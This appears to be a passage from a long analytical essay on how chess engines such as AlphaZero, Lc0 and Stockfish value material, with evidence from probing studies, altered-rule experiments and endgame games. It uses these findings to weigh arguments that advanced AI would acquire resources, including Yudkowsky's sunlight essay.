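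AlphaZero's piece values seem to depend little on the particular training run, but some of its other preferences depend on it heavily. In four separate runs, the finished network gave the first move of the Berlin Defence a probability of 5.5, 7.7, 88.9 and 92.8 percent. The preference for the Berlin that Nielsen noticed in the match games may therefore have been an accident of one run. When the researchers averaged piece values over three runs, the results were close to the traditional values and showed no sign of such a split.

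Networks with different random beginnings thus learned to value the same resource. This resembles instrumental convergence, although only in a limited way, because every run had the same objective and the thesis is about agents whose objectives differ. (Piece values do shift when the rules of chess change.)

### Where material goes inside the network

The 2021 version reports that in well-trained networks, the probes for three of Stockfish 8's scores did best at an early layer and much worse at later ones. These were the scores for threats, middlegame material (which the researchers call piece-count difference) and imbalance, which compares the types of piece on each side and rewards, for example, a pair of bishops against a bishop and a knight. If AlphaZero's network added a material score directly to its total, as programs like Stockfish 8 do, one might instead expect a probe to find that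 score in every layer up to the last.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may use this information for further calculations and then discard it, or may encode it in a more complicated form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Either way, they infer that these scores are probably intermediate steps, which help later layers but do not feed directly into the value output or the choice of move. The weight of imbalance in the value predictions stays close to zero, which supports this inference for that score.

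Stockfish's material score adjusts the value of the pieces for the phase of the game and the position. The researchers also tested a plain count on the 1, 3, 3, 5, 9 scale. In trained networks, the difference between the two sides on this scale became easier to read in later layers. Those layers therefore still represent which side is ahead in material, although Stockfish's score becomes harder to read from them. The researchers take this as evidence that AlphaZero values material differently from Stockfish, as Sadler and Regan had concluded from its games.

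The fading is only weak evidence that the network weighs material together with other features instead of adding a fixed bonus for each piece. The penalty on the probes' weights can make them miss information spread over many numbers, and the plain count is still present in the late layers, where it could influence the value output directly.

### Kramnik's comparison of four stages

Kramnik, a co-author of the study, examined the same question by looking at games. The researchers took copies of AlphaZero from four points in a single training run and had each copy play the next, with 100 games per pairing. Kramnik described the differences between the copies before seeing any of the measurements, but neither version of the study mentions hiding from him which copy was which.

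| Training steps | Wins, draws and losses for the later copy | Main difference, in Kramnik's view |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | 100, 0, 0 | The later copy has a solid grasp of material |
| 32,000 against 64,000 | 79, 20, 1 | The later copy understands king safety better and makes long-term sacrifices |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | 52, 20, 8 | The later copy knows better which attacks and sacrifices will work |

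The last row adds up to only 80 games, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. In a larger test of 2,000 games from twenty set openings, the copy from 128,000 steps was clearly stronger than the one from 64,000, winning about 46 percent of the games and losing about 8 percent.

After 16,000 training steps, AlphaZero valued the pieces only crudely. In complicated positions it made bad exchanges and lost because it ended up with less material. The 32,000-step version no longer had this problem, but it misjudged positions in which one side had more material and the other had an attack. It underestimated the 64,000-step version's long-term sacrifices and overestimated its own attacks.

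The copy from 128,000 steps, the strongest of the four, sometimes accepted the sacrifices made by the 64,000-step copy, defended against the attack, stayed ahead in material and won. Some of those sacrifices were therefore mistakes that a weaker opponent had failed to punish. The dispute over Stockfish's settings raised the same concern about AlphaZero's most famous games, but here a stronger opponent was available to check. These wins also mean that AlphaZero did not simply value material less and less as it improved.

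Kramnik's account matches the order in which the concepts began to predict the value output, which makes both more believable. The two are not fully independent, since both concern the same program and Kramnik was on the team, but he gave his account before he knew the other results. McGrath and colleagues summarise the sequence as starting with piece value, "a keystone concept". Mobility, attack and defence come next, followed by a refinement stage in which the network learns to make "sophisticated trade-offs".

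The way AlphaZero learned to value material supports the prediction that advanced AI will acquire resources. Some critics of that prediction trace the human drive for power to evolution, but AlphaZero did not evolve, and its designers gave it no drive to collect pieces. It came to prefer having more material because material helped it predict the result of a game, and so helped it win. A preference for resources can therefore arise from training that makes no reference to them.

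AlphaZero's preference for material also became more complex. More training with the same reward taught it when to give material up and when it was safe to accept a sacrifice, which is how conditional acquisition would be expected to develop. Because the reward did not change, it cannot by itself explain AlphaZero's judgement about sacrifices. The copy from 32,000 training steps had the right objective and still misjudged what its opponent was getting in return for the material. An agent at a similar stage in another field might likewise take resources that it would do better to leave, without valuing them for their own sake.

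### Playing for space while behind in material

The stages that Kramnik compared all fall within the first eighth of training. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned much later, and which human players might not know. They took positions in which two advanced copies of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, v, that told them apart:

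minimise ‖v‖₁ so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

Here v is a list of weights, not the value output. z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity along the preferred line and a rejected one, and keeping ‖v‖₁ small leaves most weights at zero. The researchers kept a direction only if examples of it improved the play of an early copy of AlphaZero. This test removed 97.6 percent of the directions. They then discarded those that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

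The remaining directions are unlabelled, and the researchers interpret them by studying positions that exemplify them. They describe one as gaining space and using it despite having less material. In one of its positions, White is a pawn behind. AlphaZero slowly advances the pawns in front of its king rather than trying to win the pawn back. It can do this because Black's pieces are passive and Black has no way to use the time.

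To test whether people could learn such ideas, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) recruited four leading grandmasters: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles built on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* reports that all four players improved, together going from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

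One of the concepts that failed was playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster who was taught it had found the pawn advance described above before any teaching, but missed some of the follow-up. In a later puzzle, AlphaZero again did not try to win back material and instead pushed a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it, because Black could reply with a rook move that kept the extra material. In its calculation, AlphaZero allowed the rook move, treated the rook as misplaced on its new square, and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's other pawns.

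The evidence is too thin to conclude that AlphaZero is free of an attachment to material that even the best humans cannot overcome. One player saw a handful of puzzles on this concept, and Schut and colleagues suggest that it may be hard and need more examples. The gains on the other concepts are also uncertain. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues concede that the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group to rule this out.

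Schut and colleagues also ran a causal test, which the probes lacked. When they strengthened the direction for a known strategic theme, such as clearing a square for another piece, AlphaZero's network solved more puzzles on that theme. They did not run this test on the value of material, so the study does not show how AlphaZero's play would change if its internal estimate of material were raised or lowered.

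Schut and colleagues also speculate that AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material than humans do. This is compatible with the finding that its piece values are close to the traditional ones, because those values are ratios averaged over many positions, and individual positions can differ greatly. In one of the puzzles, for example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where Black can drive it away by advancing a pawn one step, to h6. The bishop then retreats to a square it could have reached at once, so White seems to have wasted a move. In one continuation, however, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and goes on developing pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn's advance to h6 has exposed the black king, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

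## Piece values and self-capture under altered rules

The value of a piece depends on the rules as well as the position. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the program on nine altered versions of chess to find out which ones people might enjoy playing. Hassabis and Kramnik were co-authors, and Kramnik assessed the style of play in each version. The study also works as an experiment on the value of material, because the rules changed while the program, the training procedure and the way results were scored stayed the same.

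### Ten sets of rules

The researchers kept the standard board and starting position. Two of their nine rule changes restrict castling, the move that takes the king to safety behind its pawns, and five change how pawns move. Another makes stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, a loss for that player instead of a draw. The last lets players capture their own pieces.

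For each version, the researchers trained a network from scratch for a million steps. After training, the program played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move. It chose the first ten moves for each side partly at random, favouring those its search ranked higher, so that the games would differ. After that it always played the top-ranked move.

Tomašev and colleagues estimated piece values by fitting the tanh of a weighted sum of differences in piece counts to the results of games that AlphaZero played against itself, then dividing each weight by the pawn's. McGrath and colleagues later used the same method, but fitted the formula to the network's value output in positions from human games. The estimates from Tomašev and colleagues therefore describe how strongly each piece is associated with winning in AlphaZero's self-play, not what its network represents.

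The table gives these estimates in pawns. The last column shows the material lost by trading a rook for a bishop and a pawn, calculated as the rook's value minus the combined value of the other two.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Cost of a rook for a bishop and a pawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 1.30 |
| No-castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 0.89 |
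| No-castling (10): no castling in the first ten moves | 3.14 | 3.40 | 5.37 | 9.85 | 0.97 |
| Pawn one square: pawns never move two squares | 2.95 | 3.14 | 5.36 | 9.62 | 1.22 |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 0.63 |
| Self-capture | 3.10 | 3.22 | 5.34 | 9.42 | 1.12 |
| Pawn-back: pawns can also step back one square | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 | 0.82 |
| Semi-torpedo: pawns can also move two squares from the third rank | 2.72 | 2.95 | 4.69 | 8.30 | 0.74 |
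| Torpedo: pawns can move two squares from anywhere | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 0.12 |
| Pawn-sideways: pawns can also move one square sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 0.01 |

The piece values estimated for classical chess are close to the traditional ones, and Tomašev and colleagues take this as a sign that the estimates for the altered rules are roughly right too. The values change most where pawns gain new moves.

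Under all ten sets of rules, a queen is worth more than a rook, a rook more than a bishop, a bishop more than a knight and a knight more than a pawn. This gives some support to the idea that agents in different circumstances come to value the same resources, although the goal of the game hardly varies between the rule sets.

### The same trade at different prices

Giving up a rook for a bishop and a pawn is a sacrifice in classical chess, where the player loses 1.30 pawns' worth of material. The same trade is almost even in Torpedo, where the loss is 0.12 pawns, and in Pawn-sideways, where it is 0.01.

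An observer who counts a rook as 5 and a bishop as 3 would record the loss of a point every time AlphaZero made this trade in Torpedo. Those values are wrong for Torpedo, but the observer might conclude instead that the program was indifferent to material. The same mistake is possible in classical chess. An agent that seems to give a resource away may be trading it based on a better estimate of its worth than the observer's.

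The rules may explain why pawns matter more in Torpedo and Pawn-sideways. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen or another piece, and a Torpedo pawn can get there in half the usual time. In 28.7 percent of the Torpedo games, a pawn promoted with one of the new double steps. In Pawn-sideways, players can repair a damaged line of pawns by moving pawns sideways, so no weakness in it is permanent. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4 percent of all moves in that version.

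AlphaZero's choices seem to have matched these piece values. Tomašev and colleagues noticed that in the Pawn-sideways games it often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns. This exchange loses about a point on the traditional scale but almost nothing by the estimates for this version. They call the observation anecdotal, but it is important because it concerns what the program did, not only which pieces were associated with winning. Counting such exchanges under each set of rules would be a better test.

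The new pawn moves also created new tactics. In one Pawn-sideways game, AlphaZero, playing Black, captured a pawn with a knight and let White's king take the knight. A black pawn then stepped sideways, which opened a line towards the king and attacked a white knight. Black took that knight with a pawn on the next move and then lost the pawn, so material was level again. This was a sham sacrifice in Spielmann's sense, but it was possible only under the altered rules.

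The study also tested the King's Gambit, a centuries-old opening in which White offers a pawn on the second move in return for quick development and an attack. AlphaZero played a thousand fast games from this opening under each set of rules that allows it. Black scored substantially better than White under every one of these rule sets, so the fast games do not support this sacrifice, despite AlphaZero's reputation for sacrificing material. In a preliminary test with more thinking time, however, most games were draws.

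The gambit did worst in Pawn-sideways, as one would expect where pawns are worth more. But it did slightly better in Torpedo than in classical chess, even though pawns are also worth more in Torpedo. This is probably because the rules affect how much compensation White gets for the pawn, as well as what the pawn is worth. Torpedo favours fast attacks, which may make up for the lost pawn.

No-castling chess is a clearer example. Its piece values are close to the classical ones, yet Kramnik thought that the initiative, piece activity and attacks mattered more, because both kings have trouble finding shelter. If he is right, players should be more willing to give up material for an attack. The table would not show this, because it only estimates the values of pieces relative to each other and does not measure the value of activity.

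### What the estimates can't settle

Piece values also shift with the rules in games played by another engine. *Finding the value of pieces*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, used a similar method on games by Fairy-Stockfish, a strong engine that plays many forms of chess. It estimated that a queen is worth 9.82 pawns in ordinary chess, 3.94 in crazyhouse, where players can put the pieces they capture back on the board as their own, and 5.57 in atomic chess, where a capture also blows up nearby pieces. By the post's estimates, a player who gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn in atomic chess would gain 0.20 pawns.

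A different engine produces the same kind of shift in piece values, so the shift comes mainly from the rules of the games. Rooks are worth less in Torpedo to any strong player, however that player learned. The shift therefore gives little support, as with the human gambits, to the fifth step of the argument from chess to AI, which concerns how AlphaZero was trained. The study does show that training on results alone can produce strong play in all ten games.

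The individual figures are also not accurate to two decimal places. The material loss from trading a rook for a bishop and a pawn in ordinary chess is 0.65 when estimated from Fairy-Stockfish's games, half the estimate from AlphaZero's games. In Tomašev and colleagues' estimates, the loss falls from 1.30 to 0.63 when stalemate becomes a win, a change that Kramnik thought had little effect outside certain endgames. The drop to 0.12 and 0.01 is large even compared with these differences.

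Some of the uncertainty comes from the choice of games. In *Comments on piece values*, a follow-up to the Lichess post, ubdip concedes that the source of the data unavoidably affects the results. AlphaZero's games introduce a bias because the program usually gives up material only when its evaluation predicts compensation, so when it is behind in material, its position tends to be better than the piece count suggests. The formula uses only piece counts, so it will underestimate the value of any piece that AlphaZero often sacrifices for activity.

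These values are also ratios, as McGrath and colleagues' were, so they hide whether pawns rose or other pieces fell. Suppose the weight for a pawn in classical chess is 0.20, an invented number, which makes the weight for a rook 1.13. A rook could fall from 5.63 to 3.58 pawns in Torpedo in two ways:

| | Pawn's weight | Rook's weight | Predicted result when a rook ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 0.20 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
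| Torpedo, if only the pawn became more valuable | 0.31 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Torpedo, if only the rook became less valuable | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The published values are the same whether the pawn became more valuable or the rook became less valuable. An extra rook is as decisive as before if the pawn gained value, but matters much less if the rook lost value.

Measuring the other pieces in queens instead of pawns removes the effect of any change in the pawn's value. A knight is worth 0.32 queens and a bishop 0.35 in both classical chess and Torpedo, as one would expect if only the pawn had become stronger. A rook falls from 0.59 queens to 0.50, so it seems to have lost some value independently of the pawn. But the classical figure is the highest of the ten rook values, so part of the fall may be noise.

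A more basic limit is that no network in the study was moved to new rules after training. Each learned one game from the beginning and learned to play it well. The study did not test whether the classical network, if switched to Torpedo, would go on protecting its rooks as if they were worth 5.63 pawns.

Some evidence suggests that the classical network's habits would fit altered rules badly. When pawns can move only one square, the network trained under that rule assigns 60 percent of its probability for White's first move to four short pawn moves, while the classical network assigns them 13 percent. An agent that had learned to gather a resource under one set of conditions could likewise keep gathering it after the conditions changed, at least until further training or search corrected it.

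### Capturing one's own pieces

In ordinary chess, players can give up a piece only by letting the opponent take it. The opponent may decline. Accepting takes a move and may leave the capturing piece on a bad square, which can be part of the compensation. When players capture their own piece in self-capture chess, any benefit has to come from the space this opens and the capturing piece's new position. They also cannot have overlooked the loss, as a program might when it leaves a piece undefended in a fast game.

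AlphaZero captured at least one of its own pieces in 52.5 percent of the fast games, counting both sides. These captures made up 0.7 percent of all moves. Pawns accounted for 86.9 percent of them, bishops for 5.3, knights for 4.5, rooks for 2.3 and queens for about 1. Most of the queen captures were unnecessary and came in winning positions, where AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly.

A common benefit of self-capture is an open line. In one game, AlphaZero played Black in a position where it would have struggled to find active play under ordinary rules. A black rook captured the pawn in front of it on the edge of the board, which opened the file, and Black soon equalised and drew. AlphaZero gave up a pawn for activity, much as it had done against Stockfish.

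Self-capture can also free the king. In another game, White threatened checkmate on the next move, and Black's king escaped by taking its own rook. Elsewhere, a white king under attack took three of its own pawns at different points in the game, and White drew.

Escapes like these reveal little about how much AlphaZero values material, because almost any agent playing to win would give up a rook to avoid immediate checkmate. The rook's capture of a pawn from its own side is more informative, because it brought no immediate gain, only better prospects that AlphaZero evaluated as worth a pawn.

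In self-capture chess, a piece can help a pawn promote in the endgame by letting the pawn capture it. Kramnik gives an example with a white pawn one step from promotion, in a position where Black draws easily under ordinary rules. White moves a bishop to the last rank, diagonally in front of the pawn, and the pawn then takes the bishop and becomes a queen. White loses a piece worth 3.22 pawns and gains one worth 9.42.

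Self-capture can also make a sacrifice fail. In one position, White was two pawns behind but had a dangerous attack that might well have won in ordinary chess. Black's king captured a Black rook to avoid checkmate, and later captured another Black piece to reach safety. White's compensation for the pawns had depended on Black's pieces blocking their own king, and the new rule let Black remove them.

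Pieces are still worth about as much in self-capture chess as in classical chess, so being allowed to throw material away did not make it less useful. Nearly any piece that defends another could capture it instead, but AlphaZero took few of these opportunities. Most of those captures would waste a move as well as a piece, so their rarity does not prove any attachment to material. It does fit conditional acquisition well, since AlphaZero kept its pieces by default and removed them when it expected its position to be better without them.

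### When losing every piece wins

All nine altered versions keep checkmate as a goal. One also counts stalemate as a win, and extra pieces help a player achieve either. The altered rules change how useful each piece is, but having more pieces remains an advantage.

*A Self-Trained Engine for a Chess-variant*, a 2024 bachelor's thesis from Gothenburg by Algeskog, Erngård and colleagues, describes the antichess rules used on Lichess. A player wins by having no legal move, either because all their pieces are gone or because the remaining ones are stuck. The king is an ordinary piece that the opponent can take. Players must capture whenever they can, so each side can force the other to take its pieces.

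If AlphaZero's method had a built-in tendency to collect material, it should struggle at antichess, where a player wins by losing all their pieces or having no legal move. The thesis by Algeskog and colleagues is a modest test of this. They built an antichess program with a small network and a search like AlphaZero's, and trained it on games against itself. The best version, which had learned from about 196,000 positions in 20 hours, won 144 of its 192 games in a tournament against other versions and a player that moved at random.

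However, the program was weak. It beat Fairy-Stockfish at level 2 but lost at level 3, and the same search without a network won 135 games in the tournament, nearly as many as the program did. The result shows that this kind of training can produce an agent that wins by getting rid of its pieces, but it doesn't show how a highly capable agent would value them.

Droste and Fürnkranz had a program learn piece values by playing against itself in crazyhouse, atomic chess and suicide chess, a close relative of antichess, and found values quite different from those of standard chess. Pav's *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants* (2025) estimates piece values, including those in antichess, from games between people on Lichess.

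Stronger antichess programs also exist. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *CrazyAra* page, MultiAra, one of a family of neural-network engines inspired by AlphaZero, has supported every Lichess variant since 2021. Researchers could examine such a network as McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero's, to find out whether it learns early on that material is bad and only later learns when material is worth keeping.

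An agent trained under these rules would also have to learn that having fewer pieces is not always better. Algeskog and colleagues show a position in which White has only a rook left and seems close to winning. With correct play, Black wins by forcing the rook to capture every black piece. The extra pieces help Black because Black can choose when to give them away.

A defender of the resource-acquisition thesis could accept all of this. The thesis concerns things that help with a wide range of goals, and chess pieces lose much of their usefulness when the goal is no longer checkmate. In antichess, pieces are mostly a burden, so the thesis does not predict that agents will collect them. Computing power is useful in both chess and antichess, since a program that can search more positions will play better.

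## Pieces given away in won games

Changing the rules of chess changes what a piece is worth for the whole game. Under ordinary rules, a piece can also become nearly worthless partway through, if its owner is certain to win without it. How engines treat such pieces is relevant to the prediction that a superintelligent AI would keep taking resources no matter how many it already had.

### Stockfish's pawns and Earth's sunlight

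Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) answers people who think that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of its energy to let Earth have daylight. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. The sum is trivial to Arnault, but he won't part with it unless it buys something he wants.

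Yudkowsky uses chess to explain why at least one superintelligence would keep taking sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. Stockfish 16 has no emotions, but winning a pawn from it is very hard because it is so good at steering games towards a win. Yudkowsky argues that no equally simple version of Stockfish would be as good at winning while letting its opponent have a pawn or two, except in sacrifices that set a trap. He accepts that someone could build an engine that gives up pawns once it is sure of winning, but thinks it would be no simpler to build.

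A commenter who defended the argument sketched such an engine by adding a rule to Stockfish that makes it lose a pawn for nothing whenever its score is above +20 and would stay above +15 afterwards. The commenter agreed that this would work, but said that it is more complicated than plain Stockfish, that its programmer has to know something about how Stockfish works, and that it is stable only because Stockfish can't improve itself. On this view, an AI that takes everything useful is simpler than one that takes everything except a sliver of sunlight.

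Lc0 is a problem for the claim about simplicity, because it gives pieces away in won games without any added rule. In *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?*, an April 2020 thread on the project's discussion group, a user named Guillaume Le Blanc explained that Lc0 gives up pieces when it calculates that the result will be the same or better, and that an engine's rating depends on points scored, not on material. Lc0 had just won the Top Chess Engine Championship, so it was extremely good at winning despite giving pieces away.

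### When every move wins

AlphaZero's reward for a win did not depend on how long the win took or how much material the winner had left. Tomašev and colleagues note that they trained AlphaZero without discounting, the practice of shrinking a reward slightly for every move it takes to arrive. With a discount factor of 0.999 per move, a win in 10 moves would be worth 0.990 and a win in 100 moves 0.905, but without discounting both were worth 1.

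In the version of chess where stalemate counts as a win, 37.2 percent of AlphaZero's decisive games ended in stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues say this figure is inflated because the program often chose stalemate when it could have given checkmate. Both results earned the same reward, so nothing in training discouraged this choice. The same explanation applies to AlphaZero's unnecessary captures of its own queens in self-capture chess.

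In a won position, the values of different moves are close together, just below +1. As an invented example, suppose one move keeps an extra knight and has a true value of 0.9990, while another loses the knight and has a true value of 0.9985. If the network's estimates are off by more than 0.0005, the move that loses the knight may well get the higher estimate.

The search does little to correct this. When moves have almost equal values, the exploration bonus largely decides which one gets the most visits, and training then reinforces that choice. This bonus is the extra weight the search gives to moves that the network suggested or that it has seldom tried. As long as the game is still won, nothing in this process favours keeping the knight over giving it away, or the reverse.

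This is an example of saturation, the state in which success is so nearly certain that more resources add almost nothing to it. Maharaj and Polson's formula gives a rough idea of how quickly it sets in:

| Lead in pawns | Chance of winning | Chance with an extra knight | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 84.9% | 34.9 |
| 3 | 84.9% | 96.9% | 12.0 |
| 9 | 99.44% | 99.90% | 0.46 |
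| 20 | 99.9990% | 99.9998% | 0.0008 |

Values can also all be close to 0, when every reasonable move leads to a draw. In the Lc0 thread, Warren D. Smith described a tournament game in which Lc0 gave up its queen in a position that was probably drawn whether or not it kept the queen. This made no difference against a perfect opponent, but Smith thought it threw away reasonable winning chances against a fallible one. An engine that trains only against itself learns how much material matters against opponents of its own strength, which can be less than it matters against weaker ones.

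### A win in 192 moves

Stockfish resigned lost games in its matches with AlphaZero, so those games stop before this behaviour would be obvious. In May 2020 Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, let Lc0 and Stockfish 11 play a game through to checkmate. Each engine had three minutes for every 40 moves. He posted the game in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a forum thread from 2018.

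Lc0 played White and took whatever material it could while the game was still undecided. Between moves 37 and 55 it captured all seven of Black's remaining pawns, which left it with a knight and three pawns against a bishop, and its score rose from 2.28 to 15.67.

These scores are in pawns, but Lc0 calculates them from its value output, and near a win they exaggerate small differences. In version 0.25, Lc0 (2020) adopted the formula

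cp = 90 × tan(1.5637541897 × q)

where q is the value and cp the score in centipawns. A value of 0.98 becomes a lead of 23 pawns, and 0.99 becomes a lead of 40. Brausch used version 0.24.1, which had an older formula, so his scores can't be converted back this way, but the same caution applies to them.

After move 55, Lc0 stopped making progress. It moved its knight eleven times in a row and did not push a pawn until move 73. On move 93, Stockfish found that White could force checkmate within 26 moves. On move 107, Lc0 advanced a pawn to a square where Black's bishop could take it. On move 122, it gave up a second pawn, which had just become a queen, for that bishop, leaving Black with only a king against White's king, knight and pawn.

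The last pawn was one step from promotion on move 128. Lc0 made six other moves before promoting it to a rook on move 135. A queen would have been worth four points more and would not have caused stalemate. On move 143, Lc0 moved the rook off the file where it was protecting the knight, and Black's king took the knight. Lc0's score rose from 41.26 to 69.56.

A king and rook can always checkmate a lone king within 16 moves, but Lc0 needed 49. Its king wandered to the far side of the board, and by move 167 it was on the back rank, next to the corner. Under the 50-move rule, a game is drawn once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. As this limit approached, Lc0's score fell to 6.95 on move 183. Its play had already changed by then. Stockfish's count of the moves left until checkmate had stayed between 11 and 21 since the loss of the knight, but from move 181 it fell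 on every move but one. Lc0 gave checkmate on move 192, with one move to spare.

The mechanism described above would produce this pattern. As long as every sensible move won, the moves had nearly equal values. Once the 50-move limit was close enough for a slow move to forfeit the win, the values diverged and Lc0 played efficiently. It also never gave up the rook, which it needed because a king and knight can't force checkmate. Brausch had seen Lc0 sacrifice pieces for nothing in other games too, until the 50-move rule became a threat. He chose this game as a fine example, though, so it is probably more extreme than most.

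### Indifference or weak technique

Another possibility is that Lc0 was bad at endgames. Its early versions had several problems, which a contributor to the same forum thread listed in September 2018, including a bug in the handling of the 50-move rule that had affected almost all of the training. Another contributor complained about a game from that month against the engine Pedone, in which Lc0 failed to win with a rook and a minor piece (a knight or bishop) against two minor pieces. He thought Lc0 had exchanged minor pieces too early, and that any proper modern engine would have won.

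An indifferent engine should waste time and material but still win, while an engine with weak technique should sometimes fail to win positions it could have won. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) measures the second kind of error by checking Lc0's moves against tablebases in endgames with three or four pieces, counting the kings. It uses only positions where a wrong move was possible. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed the win.

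They tested two networks. The weak one was an early copy that had received only 60 updates since it played at random, and the strong one was the best available in May 2021. These are the totals across all the endgames they tested:

| Network and search | Mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions | Mistakes in 20,633,233 four-piece positions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, no search | 568 | 2,061,880 |
| Weak, 400 simulations | 13 | 171,936 |
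| Strong, no search | 5 | 47,581 |
| Strong, 400 simulations | 0 | 714 |
| Strong, 1,600 simulations | 0 | 89 |

With 400 simulations, half the number Lc0 uses for each move in training, the strong network made a mistake in about one four-piece position in 29,000. In king and rook against king, the endgame that Brausch's game reached, even the weak network made no mistakes with that much search. The strong network had a later addition, the moves-left output, designed to shorten wins. Haque (2021), the longer thesis behind the study, explains that the weak network dates from before this addition, so Lc0 did not need it to avoid throwing away such simple wins.

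Some of the remaining mistakes were clearly weak technique rather than choices between equally good moves. In one position, two king moves won and a third led only to a draw. Lc0's network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the better of the winning moves 0.85, and the search needed about 12,000 simulations to correct the error.

Haque and colleagues asked Lc0 for a single move in each position, so their study doesn't show whether it would go on to win the game. An engine could preserve the win with every move and never get closer to checkmate. They suggest that future work check how often this would lead to a draw under the 50-move rule. A user of another forum reported in *Endgame analysis* that when Lc0 has many ways to win, it does not look for the best one and can end up with no way to win.

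Evidence from more complicated endgames is mixed. Le Blanc reported in the Lc0 thread that a recent network, playing without search, did better than Stockfish from endgame positions and worse from middlegame ones. Le Blanc warned that the choice of positions may have biased the result, and another user called such tests useless because Lc0 normally examines many thousands of positions per move. A third user, Jack Lo, tested both engines on 100 endgame puzzles. Stockfish 11 solved 97 and Lc0 only 64, but that Lc0 network was more than a year old, and puzzles with a single solution are the hardest test for an engine that usually has several. Dietrich Kappe, who trained special endgame networks for Lc0, thought its results were quite good and its games were just ugly.

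Lc0 had weaknesses in endgames, particularly in its early years. But indifference among winning moves explains two behaviors that those weaknesses don't: promoting to a rook when a queen was available, and playing so efficiently once the 50-move limit was near.

### The moves-left output

Lc0's users wanted its wins to look better. Kappe listed three ways to do this: hand the endgame to a conventional engine, add a small bonus for material and pawn moves, or use a new output that predicts how long the game will last. The engine Scorpio already did the first. Le Blanc recalled that earlier attempts to make Lc0's endgames more attractive had weakened its play.

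The new output estimates how many moves are left in the game. Lc0's developers announced support for it on 2 May 2020, six days before Brausch's game, and started training networks to use it. They hoped it would lead the search to shorter wins and reduce what they called "shuffling". They also planned to use it in the training games, so that the network would learn to avoid aimless moves even when the output was switched off.

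The search uses the prediction to give a small bonus to moves that shorten a winning game. Lc0's settings for the final of the 21st season of the Top Chess Engine Championship limited this bonus to 0.1, on a scale where a win is worth 1 more than a draw. That should rarely make the engine risk a win. But the limit is 200 times the 0.0005 difference in the invented example, so the bonus can easily decide between two winning moves.

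Brian Richardson, a regular on the forum, wrote in *Lc0 Game Length* that the moves-left output does not seem to make Lc0 stronger but does reduce the "trolling" it was known for. The output may not have ended the trolling entirely. Lichess users discussed a game from about 2023 under the title *lmao Leelas sense of humor to sacrifice 3 queens before checkmating*. Lc0, playing Black, promoted two pawns in a row and let the same white rook take both new queens. It then gave up another queen for that rook, but this last sacrifice was a sham because Black promoted another pawn on the next move. It is unclear whether Lc0 was using the moves-left output in this game.

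The moves-left output does not measure material, but it gives extra material instrumental value again in a won game, because that material can speed up the win. A king and queen can checkmate a lone king within 10 moves, compared with 16 for a king and rook, so an engine that favors quick wins should prefer the queen.

### Why Stockfish holds on to its pawns

Stockfish's behaviour in won games also depends on its design. Its score keeps growing after a win is certain. In Brausch's game, Stockfish rated itself 13.68 pawns behind on move 68 and 63.75 behind on move 84, though the position was equally lost both times. Once it could see a forced checkmate, it still ranked positions by the number of moves to checkmate. When Stockfish is winning, the same scale ranks a lead of 21 pawns above a lead of 20, even though the extra pawn raises the chance of winning by only about four in a million on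 Maharaj and Polson's formula.

The difference comes from how each engine's search treats very small gaps between scores, not from the unit of the scores. Stockfish's search takes the higher score, however narrow the margin, so it would still choose a score of 21 pawns over one of 20 if it converted both to exact probabilities. Lc0's search averages many estimates and adds an exploration bonus, and a difference of four in a million is lost when it does so.

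Stockfish has changed a great deal since 2020, and its documentation describes its neural network's evaluation as "much less tied to material value". The developers therefore redefined the unit of its scores. Since version 15.1, a score of +1 has meant a 50 percent chance of winning instead of the value of one pawn, according to release notes quoted in the forum thread *Stockfish evaluation* (2025). Scores can still go far above +1. The developers can now also train the network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, according to the 2026 announcement of Stockfish 18. Stockfish's valuation of a pawn may therefore come partly from an engine that learned it from game results.

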